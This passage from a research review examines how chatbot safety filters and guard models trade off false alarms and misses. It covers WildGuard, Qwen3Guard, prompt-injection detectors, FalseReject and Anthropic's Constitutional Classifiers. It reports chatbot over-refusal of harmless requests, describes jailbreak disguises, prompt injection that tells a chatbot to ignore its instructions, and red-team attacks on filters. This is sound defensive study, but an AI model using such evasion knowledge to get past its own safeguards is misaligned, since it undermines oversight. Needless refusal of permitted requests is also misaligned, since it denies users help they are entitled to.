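|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5% | 18.5% | 300 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 1.9% | 18.0% | 214 |
| Attack messages | 3.6% | 13.9% | 105 |

(The first model missed all 300 by design, because workers could only submit messages that it passed.)

Adding the attack messages made the filter more cautious on ordinary Wikipedia comments. It missed fewer offensive comments but stopped more than twice as many harmless ones, and precision fell from 85% to 71%. Small talk about hobbies didn't prevent this, probably because it included few harmless messages with the same negations and figures of speech as the attacks. Part of the shift may have come from the calibration sample. The researchers used held-out messages of the kind they had added to adjust the model's constant term,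 which works like moving the threshold.

### Attackers who supply harmless look-alikes too

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to find both misses and false alarms. They trained their first model on 468,928 posts from 11 public datasets, and 22% of the posts were hateful or toxic. Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators wrote 41,255 entries. Hateful entries made up 54% of the total, 65% of the first round and about half of each later round. Half the entries in each later round were small edits that reversed the label of another entry, for example by changing the target of an insult from an ethnic group to the local council.

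In the first round, the model wrongly flagged 64.6% of the annotators' harmless entries and missed 49.2% of the hateful ones. In the fourth round, the model then in use wrongly flagged 23.7% and missed 31.7%, although the annotators had become more skilled. The researchers also tested their models on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short texts that test for known weaknesses.

| Model's training data | HateCheck: false-alarm rate | HateCheck: miss rate |
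|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Under 33% | Over 40% |
| With round 1 added | 33% | 9% |
| With rounds 1 to 3 added | 7% | 5% |

After the first round, the model had far fewer misses but more false alarms. Both error rates were low once the training data included the balanced rounds and their edited pairs. This fits the idea that harmless look-alikes prevent over-caution, but the comparison does not isolate their effect. More than a third of the first round's entries were already harmless, and the researchers repeated the second round's data 100 times when training the later models. They had also told annotators to exploit some of the weaknesses that HateCheck measures. All the other test sets came from the annotators' own entries, so error rates on ordinary posts remain unknown.

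### Does adversarial sampling make filters over-cautious?

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test by removing the harmless examples from the training of a guard model, a filter that screens requests to chatbots, and keeping everything else the same. An automated attacker disguises prompts, making harmful ones look innocent and making harmless ones likely to cause false alarms. The guard model trains on both kinds, along with the original prompts. The table shows its false-alarm rates on everyday practical questions and on harmless requests that filters tend to refuse.

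| Harmless prompts in training | Everyday questions | Requests that filters tend to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised and plain | 1.2% | 20% |
| Plain only | 18.5% | 41% |
| None | 41.8% | 75% |

The versions with fewer harmless examples also caught more harmful prompts, which Qi and colleagues suggest may reflect greater caution instead of a better grasp of what users intend. Even plenty of plain harmless prompts did not make up for the missing disguised ones. If the only disguised prompts in the training data are harmful, a filter can treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm, as with the word "gay" in the Wikipedia comments. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a simpler case. A detector trained on plain harmful requests flagged 78% of harmless prompts inside a wrapper that attackers use. With wrapped harmless prompts in the training data, this fell to 0%,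 and the detector still caught every harmful request. The detector could presumably learn to ignore that wrapper easily, since training and testing seem to have used the same one.

Whether adversarial sampling makes a filter over-cautious depends heavily on which harmless examples accompany the attacks. Redwood's contractors, like Dinan and colleagues' workers, looked only for misses, yet the false-alarm rate of Redwood's classifier hardly changed. One reason is that the researchers reset the threshold for each classifier by the same quality rule, which would have offset a general rise in scores. Another is that the contractors accidentally supplied harmless look-alikes, since about two thirds of their attack snippets turned out to be harmless. Those snippets had scored below 0.05, so they were not false alarms at that level, but many were probably close to the boundary, and some may have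 scored above the final threshold of 0.0018.

### Programs as attackers

Most recent projects replace the contractors with language models, which produce attacks faster but make labels less reliable. Ziegler and colleagues had tried this and given up, partly because the model often produced false alarms when they wanted misses. Other projects look for false alarms as well as misses. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, attribute false alarms to a shortage of harmless text on sensitive subjects. Their generator rewrites both safe and unsafe examples, and they add only the rewrites that the classifier gets wrong to the training data. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, train a chatbot instead of a separate filter, and reward the attacker for provoking either a harmful answer or a needless refusal.

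Such rewards assume that a rewritten example keeps its original label. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple, 2025) describes a generator rewarded for writing examples that were difficult for a classifier. The generator soon learned to write unsafe text with a "safe" label and safe text with an "unsafe" one, so the classifier's correct answers counted as errors. An earlier version of the generator, fine-tuned on difficult examples without this reward, gave mixed results. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, the classifier's area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.74 to 0.78, but its F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.57. It ranked prompts better but balanced precision and recall worse at its threshold, probably because the new examples had shifted its scores. These figures don't show whether it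 flagged more prompts or fewer.

### Robustness since 2022

Later work supports Redwood's finding that training on attacks makes a filter harder to fool without making it secure. In Qi and colleagues' tests, types of attack left out of training got past an early version of the guard model 54% of the time and the last version 26%. *FORK* (2026) describes a guardrail and an attacker that took turns improving. Most of the guardrail's gains came early. After that, about a third of attacks still succeeded within five attempts, and each new attacker did slightly better against the current guardrail. The completion rate for harmless tasks stayed between 81.5% and 85.6%, so the guardrail did not become more robust by blocking them. These figures come from the 65 cases used in training, and results on new cases could be worse.

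*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compares how much attackers and defenders gain from more computing power. When both sides doubled their computing power, attacks succeeded more often against classifiers of every size studied, although the trend suggests that larger models could eventually favour the defender. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) reuses Redwood's stories and attack examples to compare two training methods, neither of which needs people to write attacks. One disturbs the classifier's internal representations during training, and the other disturbs the numerical codes for the input words. The first often gave a better balance between ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack.

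Developers now commonly use adversarial prompts to train chatbot filters such as WildGuard, and Anthropic has paid people to attack its filters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes detectors that find harmful requests by reading a chatbot's internal signals, which takes little compute. The detectors work well enough for a real product, but the paper does not fully solve the problem of disguised requests.

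## Guard models for chatbots: which harmless prompts were in the training set

A guard model is a safety filter that screens users' requests before they reach a chatbot, or the chatbot's answers before they reach the user. Some companies screen both. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison of such filters, blocking a bad request early saves the cost of answering it, while screening the answer catches harmful text that innocent-looking requests produce.

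OpenAI could train its moderation filter on its own traffic. Builders without a popular chatbot use prompts that people write for safety datasets, prompts that language models generate, and logs of real chats that a few organisations publish. *TRACE* (2026) lists the training data of thirteen guard models. The sizes it gives range from 10,500 examples for Google's ShieldGemma to 1.19 million for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Eleven of the thirteen models rely at least partly on in-house data, so outsiders can rarely check which harmless prompts went into them. Qi and colleagues trained a guard model without any harmless prompts and found that these prompts can matter a great deal.

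### WildGuard's harmful and harmless prompts

The Allen Institute for AI released all 86,759 training examples for its guard model, WildGuard. In *WILDGUARD*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) distinguish direct prompts, which ask for something openly, from adversarial prompts, which disguise the request, for example as role-play. They generated harmful direct prompts in 13 categories of risk. GPT-4 wrote two kinds of harmless direct prompt. Some only sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), and others ask about sensitive subjects. WildTeaming, a system that collects disguises from real chats, rewrote both harmful and harmless prompts in adversarial form.

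The table counts training examples, so a prompt that appears once with a refusal and once with a compliant answer counts twice. The training set includes both versions because WildGuard is also trained to judge answers.

| Source | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, direct | 22,575 | 8,948 |
| Generated, adversarial | 20,267 | 20,089 |
| Written by people | 2,130 | 7,361 |
| Real chats | 944 | 944 |

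(Another 3,501 examples, mostly with harmless prompts, teach WildGuard to recognise unusual refusals.)

The adversarial prompts in WildGuard's training set are split almost evenly between harmful and harmless, so a disguise doesn't indicate whether the request inside is harmful. The direct prompts are 72% harmful. Overall, a little over half the examples are harmful, compared with about 7% of the real prompts in ToxicChat.

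Real chats make up only 2% of WildGuard's training examples. OpenAI's moderation filter labeled them, so harmful prompts that it missed could have entered the set as harmless ones. Rao and colleagues also trained WildGuard without each source in turn. Leaving out the real chats lowered its F1 on ToxicChat by 10.3 points.

| Source removed | F1, average of five public tests | F1, WildGuard's own test | F1, adversarial part of own test |
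|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 88.9 | 85.5 |
| Generated, direct | 83.6 | 89.8 | 85.7 |
| Generated, adversarial | 84.6 | 84.4 | 77.1 |
| Written by people | 84.8 | 86.8 | 84.5 |
| Real chats | 83.9 | 88.7 | 84.6 |

The results on the public tests support Rao and colleagues' conclusion that every source is essential, but WildGuard did slightly better on its own test without the direct prompts.

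F1 also doesn't show whether the extra errors were false alarms or misses. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a filter would score 77.1 if it missed 37% of the harmful prompts and made no false alarms, or if it missed nothing and stopped 59% of the harmless prompts. Each row of the table removes harmful and harmless prompts together, so the table can't show what the harmless ones contributed. Qi and colleagues' experiment remains the better evidence on that.

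Rao and colleagues measured false alarms and misses separately in one of their tests. They placed several filters around Tulu 2, a chatbot that answered most disguised harmful requests, and sent it 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless adversarial prompts.

| Filter | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% |
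| Aegis Guard, permissive version | 32.7% | 3.6% |
| MD-Judge | 25.7% | 4.4% |
| Aegis Guard, defensive version | 12.4% | 16.0% |

WildGuard was clearly the best on both measures, with only one needless refusal. But WildTeaming also produced the test prompts, so WildGuard had trained on the same kinds of disguise, in both harmful and harmless prompts.

### Setting caution with the mix of examples

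The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that raising the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples from 1:1 to 2:1 made the model more permissive, so it began to pass borderline prompts it had previously flagged. The base-rate formula predicts this. Doubling the ratio halves the odds of harm, so prompts that used to score between 0.50 and 0.67 fall below a threshold of 0.5.

The team used this effect to find borderline prompts. It split the training data in two and trained a strict model and a loose model on each half, using different mixes of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair labelled the other half, and the team put prompts on which the two models disagreed into a third class, "controversial". (The report describes the strict model as the one with extra safe examples, which contradicts its own finding and is probably a slip.) Companies that use Qwen3Guard can choose a strict mode,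 which blocks controversial prompts, or a loose mode, which allows them.

Which mode scores better depends on the test. On ToxicChat, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 of 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On Aegis, another public test, it scores 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. The report's headline average of 90.0 over seven English tests uses the better mode for each test. A company has to pick a mode without knowing the correct labels, and with either mode fixed, the average is about 86, almost the same as WildGuard's 85.8.

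Qwen3Guard's training data also includes pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". This pair can teach the model that "make" is harmless, but not that a prompt containing "bomb" can be harmless too. The team also instructed its generator to use words such as "TNT" in harmful prompts about explosives. Unless harmless prompts contain those words too, the model could learn to treat the words themselves as signs of harm, as happened with "gay" in the Wikipedia comments.

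The Chinese company Ant Group gives a full account of the training mix for DT-Guard, a newer guard model. Liu, Miao and colleagues (*DT-Guard*, 2026) started with 1.9 million examples and used a language model, GLM-5.1, to check the existing labels. Where its label differed from the original, it labelled the example three more times. Experts reviewed the cases where all three new labels agreed, and the rest became "borderline". The final 811,897 examples are 55% safe, 39% unsafe and 6% borderline. The researchers chose this ratio partly to keep enough safe examples to limit needless refusals.

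Their results don't show whether the ratio had that effect. They report average F1 scores (0.886 on prompts, compared with 0.852 for Qwen3Guard), and none of the training variants they list changes the share of safe examples. Only 1.4% of DT-Guard's examples are harmful prompts that an attacker has disguised, compared with 23% for WildGuard.

### The word "ignore"

Some guard models screen for prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts new instructions into the text a chatbot reads. A typical injection tells the chatbot to ignore its previous instructions, but harmless text can also contain the word "ignore". In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) tested whether detectors could distinguish such text from injections.

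The researchers ranked words by frequency in injections and in ordinary prompts, and took those that ranked much higher in injections. A language model and then people removed irrelevant words, leaving 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of them, and the researchers checked each sentence by hand. The resulting test, NotInject, has 339 sentences, including a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning.

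The table gives error rates on NotInject, on other harmless prompts and on real injections. The other harmless prompts come partly from WildGuard's test set, so some of them are look-alikes or have disguises too.

| Detector | False alarms, NotInject | False alarms, other prompts | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 2.9% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 8.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 6.5% |
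| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 51.4% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 46.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, prompted | 0.3% | 4.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 13.3% | 9.2% | 20.9% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 22.6% |

The first three detectors flag most harmless prompts of any kind, so trigger words explain only part of their false alarms. The effect of trigger words is clearer in ProtectAIv2, which raises three times as many false alarms on NotInject as on other harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 does best on NotInject because it flags few prompts of any kind, even injections.

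Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a similar contrast on other data. Deepset's detector, trained on only 546 examples, caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82% of harmless prompts. ProtectAI's detector flagged only 4% of harmless prompts but missed 92% of injections hidden in material such as emails. Meta seems to have moved from many false alarms towards many misses. Its newer PromptGuard 2 flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts and missed 63% of the hidden injections.

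### A thousand harmless sentences

Li and Liu trained their own detector, InjecGuard, on 20 public datasets. Some formats that attackers use, such as CSV files, were rare in these datasets, so Li and Liu had GPT-4o-mini write 435 more examples in 17 formats. The final training set had 61,089 harmless examples and 15,666 injections.

Li and Liu looked for the detector's shortcuts by giving it every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an injection, so any word the detector flagged was a false alarm. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences with random combinations of the flagged words, and retrained the detector from scratch with these sentences included.

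| Training data | False alarms, NotInject | False alarms, other prompts | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 24.8% | 21.5% | 29.8% |
| With injections in rare formats added | 35.7% | 18.6% | 24.1% |
| With 1,000 harmless sentences also added | 12.7% | 14.3% | 22.6% |

The added injections made up less than 1% of the training set. They reduced misses and false alarms on other prompts but increased false alarms on trigger words by 11 percentage points. Adding the 1,000 harmless sentences more than reversed that increase without causing more misses. Fine-tuning the existing detector on those sentences, instead of retraining it, was much less effective and left a false-alarm rate of 31.9% on NotInject.

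Li and Liu point out that their method doesn't train on NotInject. But GPT-4o-mini wrote both the training and test sentences, each with one to three suspicious words, so InjecGuard may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o-mini's style. The drop from 18.6% to 14.3% on other harmless prompts is better evidence of a general improvement, because those prompts came from elsewhere.

### Refusals trained into the chatbot

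A chatbot can also learn to refuse harmful requests itself. It then has no separate filter and no threshold to adjust, and a false alarm is a refusal to answer a harmless request, often called over-refusal. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, generated harmless look-alikes to reduce it:

1. A language model picks out the people, places, objects and ideas in known harmful prompts and maps how they are related.
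2. A second model, the generator, uses this map to write a prompt that looks harmful but isn't.
3. Another model judges whether the prompt is really unsafe and gives the generator feedback.
4. Several chatbots receive the prompt. It goes forward only if at least one refuses to answer.
5. A final model decides whether the prompt is truly harmless. If it isn't, or if no chatbot refused, the generator tries again.

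This method uses adversarial sampling to find false alarms, whereas Redwood's contractors searched for misses. It produced about 15,000 training prompts and 1,100 human-checked test prompts. When Zhang and colleagues gave the test prompts to 29 chatbots, leading models of the time such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully answered fewer than half. Larger models did not reliably answer more. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters fully answered 78%, while Llama 3.1 with 405 billion fully answered 56%.

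Each training prompt comes with a model answer that distinguishes a safe reading of the prompt from an unsafe one, responds to the safe reading in detail and explains the concern about the unsafe one. Zhang and colleagues mixed 1,300 of these examples with 12,000 from general training data, and trained five small models with and without the 1,300. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. OR-Bench is an independent collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, and AdvBench and Sorry-Bench contain harmful requests.

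| Training data | Refused, FalseReject | Refused, OR-Bench | Fully answered, AdvBench | Fully answered, Sorry-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 42.6% | 55.4% | 0% | 5.3% |
| General + FalseReject | 1.2% | 35.3% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Reasoning | 2.7% | 1.7% | 82.9% | 67.1% |
| Reasoning + FalseReject | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |

With general training data, all five models refused 30% to 43% of the FalseReject test prompts at first and at most 4.4% afterwards. Llama improved only about half as much on OR-Bench, probably because FalseReject's training and test prompts come from the same process.

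In the rows for reasoning data, which consists of worked solutions to problems, training on FalseReject stopped the model from fully answering harmful requests, even though every FalseReject prompt is meant to be harmless. A classifier that received 1,300 more harmless examples would probably become more permissive. But a chatbot also learns from the wording of the answers, and these answers show it how to withhold help with the unsafe reading of a prompt.

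The scoring favours cautious partial answers, because Zhang and colleagues count them as successes whether the request was harmful or harmless. A chatbot that gave only partial answers would therefore get perfect scores on both kinds of request. The method clearly reduces outright refusals, but the table can't show how often the trained model fully answers harmless requests.

### A fall of 57 points

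Training on harmless prompts that look harmful helps a guard model most with similar prompts, and the same is probably true of training on harmful examples. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The last column below covers all the harmless prompts in the test.

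| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmless prompts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 8.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 8.2% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 12.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 2.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 35.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |

Accuracy on the new prompts is almost the same as the share of harmful prompts caught, because 135 of the 145 are labeled "harmful". A filter that stopped everything would score 93%. Young considers Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B the best at handling new prompts because its accuracy fell only 6.5 points from public prompts to new ones. But the two models whose accuracy fell least also stopped the most harmless prompts, about a third of them. Their accuracy on public prompts was not much better than random guessing, which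 would show no drop on new prompts.

Qwen3Guard did let through most of the prompts Young had labelled harmful. It classified 49 of the 145 prompts correctly, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 labelled harmful. Even with so few prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, far too small to explain the 57-point drop.

The labels are a more serious problem. Of the new prompts, 47 present a request as research and 28 as company business. The rest include pleas for special treatment and "boundary cases". Some of the published examples look harmless, such as a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. In another, a customer who missed a return deadline because of a grandmother's death asks for help getting a refund. Young apparently counted these as harmful, since the error rates for their categories consist almost entirely of misses. Young reports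 very high agreement between annotators, but two annotators could agree on such labels even if a guard model's builders deliberately trained it to pass similar questions. WildGuard's training data, for instance, includes many harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

### Had the models seen the test?

Young suggests that the public prompts, or similar ones, may have been in the models' training data. This could inflate the public scores, but Young acknowledges that the comparison can't prove that it happened. The new prompts are also harder and differ in style, with professional or emotional justifications instead of open requests for malware. A model that had never seen the public prompts could therefore still do worse on the new ones.

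Searching the training data for the test prompts would help to settle whether the models had memorised them. WildGuard, which lost 45.6 points, is a good candidate because its training data are public. Another check would be to test Qwen3Guard on new prompts written in the style of the public ones. If it did as well on those, memorised prompts could not explain its high score.

Fomin's experiments show that a detector can be less accurate on a new dataset even if it hasn't memorised any test prompts. He trained simple detectors on a chatbot's internal signals, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. In the usual test, where a detector trains on other prompts from the same dataset, the probability that it scored an attack higher than a harmless prompt was 99.6%. This fell to 91.2% in a stricter test that left the whole dataset out of training.

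The difference was larger for some individual datasets. One contains only harmless emails from the energy company Enron. The detector stopped 0.8% of these emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. On a dataset of attempts to extract a secret password from a chatbot, the miss rate rose from 0.5% to 20.6%.

Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a detector can score well by recognising the source. Another simple classifier, using the same signals, identified a prompt's source 89% of the time. OpenAI's filter had similarly learned to associate "#" with hate. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including balancing the classes and reweighting the examples, but none closed the gap.

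Unfamiliar sources could therefore account for part of Qwen3Guard's drop. But Fomin's largest loss on a single dataset was 25 points, so the harder prompts, the disputed labels and possibly memorised test prompts may all have contributed to the other 32 points. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

### New prompts with harmless counterparts

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test that avoids the main weakness of Young's new prompts by including many harmless ones. It is based on more than 1,000 safety rules extracted from over 150 policy documents. Language models with few safety restrictions wrote texts that broke each rule, then rewrote those texts to comply with the rule while staying on the same topic. The full set has over 100,000 examples, including conversations and disguised attacks.

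The results for 19 guard models varied widely by subject. WildGuard caught 85% of the harmful examples written for platforms such as Instagram and X, 77% in finance, 64% in law and 50% in computer code. If half the examples in each test are harmful, its F1 scores imply that it wrongly flagged very roughly 40% of the harmless examples for those platforms and about 1% in finance. A guard model can therefore be too cautious on one subject and too permissive on another, and changing its threshold would reduce one problem but worsen the other.

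Kang and colleagues conclude that guard models often err toward misses rather than false alarms. ShieldGemma's 9-billion-parameter version, for example, caught only 1% of the harmful finance examples. Some of these misses reflect a difference in rules, because ShieldGemma's builders never set out to enforce financial regulations. Newer models in the same series covered more kinds of risk but sometimes did worse on common ones.

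### The 2026 guardrail benchmark

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, produced its comparison in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose guard models were among those tested. The firm says it carried out the analysis independently. Each model classified 7,232 prompts, with 1,699 from WildGuard's test set, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest. XSTest contains hand-written harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, along with harmful prompts for contrast.

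The headline score is the average F1 on the three sets, and F1 depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. A guard model with a 10% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate would score about 0.89 on XSTest, where 44% of the prompts are harmful, but only 0.56 on ToxicChat, where about 7% are. False alarms lower the ToxicChat score more because a larger share of its prompts are harmless, which helps explain why Qwen3Guard does better there in loose mode.

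Artificial Analysis therefore also reports the share of harmful prompts caught and the share of harmless ones allowed through, and recommends choosing a guard model based on which error is worse for the application. A social platform might accept some misses to avoid annoying its users, while a medical service might accept more false alarms.

All three test sets were public by 2024, so a high score is weak evidence that a model will do well on new prompts. WildGuard has a further advantage on its own test set, because the same process generated its training data. For the other models, WildGuard's test set is closer to the stricter kind of test that Fomin recommends, at least if they weren't trained on WildGuard's public training data.

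## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: the threshold depends on a second sample

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built filters for one narrow kind of harm, help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, whereas most guard models cover many kinds. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated the filters' training text from written rules and set the thresholds on a separate calibration sample, so the error rates depend on both the training examples and the calibration examples.

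### Training text from written rules

The rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, are lists of forbidden and allowed subjects in plain English. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The allowed list covers harmless chemistry, such as school experiments and cleaning products; other kinds of harm that this filter should ignore, such as insider trading; and everyday subjects. Some of the everyday subjects are deliberate look-alikes that share words with the forbidden list, such as "purification of natural gas" and "increasing concentration when working".

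Sharma and colleagues turn the lists into a filter as follows:

1. A version of Claude without training to refuse writes requests on the listed subjects.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Programs translate, paraphrase and disguise the texts to make them more varied.
4. The researchers add a pool of ordinary harmless requests and answers, which they collected from contractors instead of taking them from users.
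5. They train one classifier on requests and another on answers. The second scores an answer while Claude is writing it and can stop it partway.

Each text gets its label from the rule used to generate it, so people don't have to label the texts one by one. The method is closer to uniform coverage than to on-distribution sampling, because every subject on the list gets examples, even if users rarely raise it.

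Adding text from the allowed list improved attack detection by more than 40%, even though the comparison classifier still had the contractors' harmless examples. Harmless examples can reduce misses because the researchers compared classifiers at a fixed limit on false alarms. A classifier that gives harmless chemistry high scores needs a higher threshold to stay within that limit, and more attacks then score below it. Leaving out any one of the three groups also made the classifiers worse.

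The researchers also trained the request classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. Harmless text can resemble coded communication too. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters*, a help page for a later model, the filters can react to git commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that identify saved versions of a program.

### From 44% to 0.38%

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers had prioritized resistance to attack in both its design and its thresholds. For the improved version, they greatly extended the list of allowed subjects, generated more training text with more kinds of rewriting, and reset the thresholds.

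They also left machine-written attacks out of the training data for the chemical-weapons filter. In early experiments, the supposedly harmless examples among these attacks were so close to the forbidden subjects that they made the labels unreliable. Qi and colleagues had found that disguised harmless prompts greatly reduced false alarms, but such examples can help only if they are harmless.

| Version | Forbidden subjects | Refusals on Claude.ai |
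|---|---|---|
| Prototype | All four kinds of weapon | About 44% |
| Improved | All four kinds of weapon | About 1.74% |
| Improved | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without the filter |

The fair comparison is between 44% and 1.74%, which is still a very large drop. The 0.38-point figure in the paper's summary is for a narrower set of rules and counts only refusals beyond those Claude would have made anyway. It comes from 5,000 random conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points.

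Raising the thresholds alone would have reduced refusals but increased misses. The improved version, however, let through fewer of the sampled attacks that people had tried against the prototype. This suggests that it was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, although the comparison favours it because nobody had designed those attacks to defeat it. The researchers changed so much at once that the effect of the new training text alone is unknown.

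### Choosing the calibration sample

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within limits on false alarms. Most of the limits applied to WildChat, a public set of real conversations with ChatGPT. The filter could add at most 0.5 percentage points of refusals on WildChat's longer conversations, and the limit for single requests was 5%. It could also add at most 5 points on OR-Bench, the collection of harmless prompts that look harmful.

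These limits are averages over mostly ordinary conversations, so they do little to protect people who ask about chemistry. The table shows how often the chemical-weapons filter stopped different kinds of input.

| Inputs | Stopped by the filter |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam-style test | 1.50% |
| WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
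| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a test of expert knowledge | 26.05% |

(The first and third rows count only refusals that the filter added.)

The filter was nearly 70 times as likely to stop an expert chemistry question as a random conversation. Larger classifiers generally stopped fewer of the exam and expert questions at the same detection rate for attacks. Sharma and colleagues therefore expect better models to stop fewer such questions.

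A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler rule, setting the thresholds so that the filter refused 0.1% of WildChat. It applied this rule to the old design, which has separate classifiers for requests and answers, and to a new exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request. Both designs covered all four kinds of weapon.

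On Anthropic's own traffic, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries, or 380 per million, where the WildChat rate would predict 1,000. The classifier and its threshold were the same, so the difference must come from the queries. A filter's false-alarm rate therefore depends on the traffic it is measured on as well as on the filter.

The refusal rate also doesn't fall by a fixed proportion between WildChat and Anthropic's traffic. The old design, with its threshold set by the same rule, refused 0.073% of Anthropic's traffic, about a quarter less than its rate on WildChat. The exchange classifier's rate fell by more than 60%. Part of this difference may come from the traffic, because the two filters protected different versions of Claude.

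The choice of threshold also complicates comparisons over time. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the final 2026 system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from 0.38%. But the old design had already reached 0.073% after recalibration, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The comparison with 0.38% is also rough, because that figure was measured under different rules and as a share of conversations, while the 2026 rates are shares of queries.

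### A first stage that only escalates

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the old design. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues split the work between two stages. The first stage uses little computing power and checks every exchange. It passes suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage, which can refuse them. A false alarm in the first stage uses a little extra computing time, but the user still gets an answer if the second stage finds nothing wrong.

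In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple classifier that adds up weighted signals from inside Claude as it writes. During a month of tests on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of queries to the next stage, and the system as a whole refused 0.05% of all queries. If the probe had refused queries instead of escalating them, users would have received about 110 times as many refusals.

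The stages combine by multiplication:

false-alarm rate = share of harmless inputs escalated × share of those that the second stage stops

share of attacks caught = share of attacks escalated × share of those that the second stage stops

Suppose the first stage escalates 98% of attacks and the second stops 95% of those. The system then stops about 93% of all attacks. The second stage only checks what the first escalates, so it can correct the first stage's false alarms but not its misses. The first stage therefore needs a very low threshold for escalation.

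In an earlier two-stage version, the researchers calibrated each stage on a sample suited to the error it was most likely to cause. They set the first threshold on attacks from their own tests, so that the great majority of those attacks would go on to the second stage. They set the second threshold on WildChat, so that the second stage alone would refuse 0.1% of it. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage, and the system as a whole refused 0.036% of traffic.

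With its threshold also set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the final system's probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, a weakness its average rate doesn't show. The final decision uses a weighted average of the two stages' scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe, so its extra false alarms could cause some harmless scientific requests to be refused. They would matter little if the probe served only as a first stage.

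### Misses measured on attackers

Anthropic paid people to attack each system by looking for a method that could get detailed answers to several forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious weakness when a method got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Refusals on real traffic | Serious weaknesses | Attackers' queries | Weaknesses per 1,000 queries |
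|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Earlier two-stage version | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The final system has the lowest rate of weaknesses, but the counts are small. If it and the old design were equally easy to break, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the final system about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed some of the questions and the rewards between rounds. Experts outside the paid programme found broadly effective attacks on the earlier two-stage version, but only with substantial effort and automated tools.

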